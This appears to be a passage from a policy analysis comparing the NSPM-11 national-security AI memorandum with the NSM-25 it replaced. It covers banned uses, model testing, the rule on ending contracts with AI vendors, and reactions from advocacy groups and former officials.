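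Section 3(f) of NSPM-11 "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance", with no exceptions. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) also describes NSM-25 as rescinded and replaced, but the introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of assessments from the Council on Foreign Relations, refers to the revocation of "certain restrictions".

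NSPM-11 does not define "associated guidance", but the phrase almost certainly covers the Framework, which officials wrote to fulfil section 4.2 of NSM-25. It is less clear whether it also covers each agency's own AI policies. Section 3(e) requires agencies to update their relevant policies once new guidance arrives, which suggests that Trump expected some of them to remain in place until then.

| Subject | NSM-25 and the Framework | NSPM-11 |
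|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Nine, most with qualifications | Censoring free speech, embedding ideological bias, unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| High-impact AI | Minimum practices before use | No such category; a new governance policy due by 3 September 2026 |
| Autonomous weapons | Left to Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | Left to the same directive, with an update due by 3 September 2026 |
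| Purpose of waivers | To set aside a safeguard | To keep a supplier that the agency would otherwise have to drop |
| First report of a waiver | To the national security adviser within three days | To two White House advisers within 30 days |
| Diplomacy | A strategy on international norms | A strategy for sharing findings on foreign AI threats with allies |

Trump kept the aim of adopting commercial AI quickly, the emphasis on hiring specialists, and the principle that commanders and agency heads answer for how their people use AI. He dropped the detailed rules. The public text of NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons, though Trump also ordered a classified annex that might. The public text also does not continue Biden's work on international norms, let alone move towards Chengeta's treaties. Section 4(e) instead directs intelligence agencies to study foreign "AI governance and policies"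 that threaten American interests.

The new governance policy determines what replaced the Framework. Trump assigned it to OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body whose structure he set out in *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12*. In Section 3(c) of NSPM-11, he asked them to stay as close as they can to the rules for ordinary federal AI, "to the extent appropriate". Toomey had wanted national security agencies to offer the notice and redress that ordinary rules then provided. A close match might give him some of that, but the qualification lets the drafters leave out notice and redress.

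### Where testing now sits

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, writes that Biden sent the testing of frontier models through a civilian standards body, while Trump has brought testing in-house. This is only partly right, because agencies under Biden already judged for themselves whether a model was fit for their own use, while the AI Safety Institute (AISI) tested for danger to the public.

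NSPM-11 mainly adds common methods for fitness tests. It gave the Pentagon, acting through the head of the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit them. Trump also called for a shared test range, if Congress pays for it.

The bigger change is in testing for public danger. The Commerce Department renamed AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. NSPM-11 gives the center no task and is not addressed to Commerce. Revoking NSM-25 removed the office's presidential charter but did not abolish the office, which predated NSM-25. Three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026). According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), that order makes the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency responsible for classified benchmarks of what models can do in cyber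 operations. The tests under NSM-25 covered more than cyber dangers.

Developers still take part voluntarily, and may give the government access up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners. But Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company then disabled them worldwide. The models became available again at the start of July. Biden had not given AISI the power to hold back a model, but the episode showed that the government could do so under other laws.

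### The rule on ending contracts

Section 3(b) of NSPM-11 directs the Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence and other agency heads to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The section also covers subcontractors. An agency may terminate for default, which treats the company as having failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault. Either way, the agency must act within existing law.

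The policy most likely to matter, in section 2(c), bars any company from being able to prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, to disable or degrade it, or to materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A developer that updates a model on its own servers every few weeks would therefore need government approval for any material change to the version the military uses.

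Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) describes the rule as ending contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. Officials may well apply it that way after the Anthropic dispute, but the wording of Section 2(c) is narrower and covers the power to interfere with a system. A company that asks for a ban on mass surveillance during negotiations has not disabled anything. A model trained to refuse such work is a harder case, because the refusal does prevent a use. Nguyen similarly says that NSPM-11 gives the government control of a deployed system but leaves open who decides what the system may lawfully do.

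Agencies can keep using a company for up to a year when they would otherwise have to drop it, if they need it for national security. Fudan University calls this an internal contradiction and, citing Breaking Defense, reports that the NSA kept using an Anthropic model after the company's break with the Pentagon. The exception looks more like an admission by the government that a ban could hurt it as well as the supplier. Biden's waivers had a similar purpose, but they set aside a protection for the public.

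### The administration's reasons and the replies

In NSPM-11, Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and dangerous dependence on single vendors. The fact sheet adds that NSM-25 burdened agencies with "ideological mandates". It does not identify them, but the most likely target is the Framework's instruction that chief AI officers promote equity and inclusion in how their agencies governed AI. Neither document gives an example of a project that the rules delayed, although most of the safeguards took effect in April 2025, under Trump's own officials, who could have documented such delays. The Pentagon's experience with Claude gives better support to the worry about relying on one vendor, but neither document explains how NSM-25 caused that dependence.

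In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC mainly objects that NSPM-11 gives agencies little guidance on protecting rights and contains nothing like the Framework. This is a fair description of the memorandum itself, though section 3(c) did order a replacement policy. EPIC also objects that the text refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", when the law also protects many noncitizens. Section 2(d) requires all use of AI to respect the Constitution, and a memorandum can't take away anyone's constitutional rights, but the wording could still affect how carefully an agency treats a foreign resident. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI was leaving Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

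Some supporters came from groups that favour AI safeguards. Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, quotes Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who praised the attention to technical talent, secure computing, testing and updated rules for autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who had worked on emerging technology, saw "more continuity than change" and approved of keeping humans accountable. Horowitz's view describes the two memoranda's aims well but understates the loss of the Framework, which had turned accountability into specific duties such as testing for bias and recording each waiver.

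Horowitz's own reservation was that rules relying on the chain of command work only if the people in it respect other institutions, and he doubted that this White House did. He and Nguyen both wanted Congress to act, and Nguyen wanted it to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance and the testing arrangements into statute.

Deeks had also urged Congress to find out how agencies were carrying out NSM-25. NSPM-11 requires no reports to Congress, and getting information from contractors has become harder. According to Crowell & Moring, on 20 November 2026 Trump ordered all federal contractors to notify the White House immediately of congressional requests about their work with the executive branch. They must also withhold any communications that the White House or the contracting agency considers privileged.
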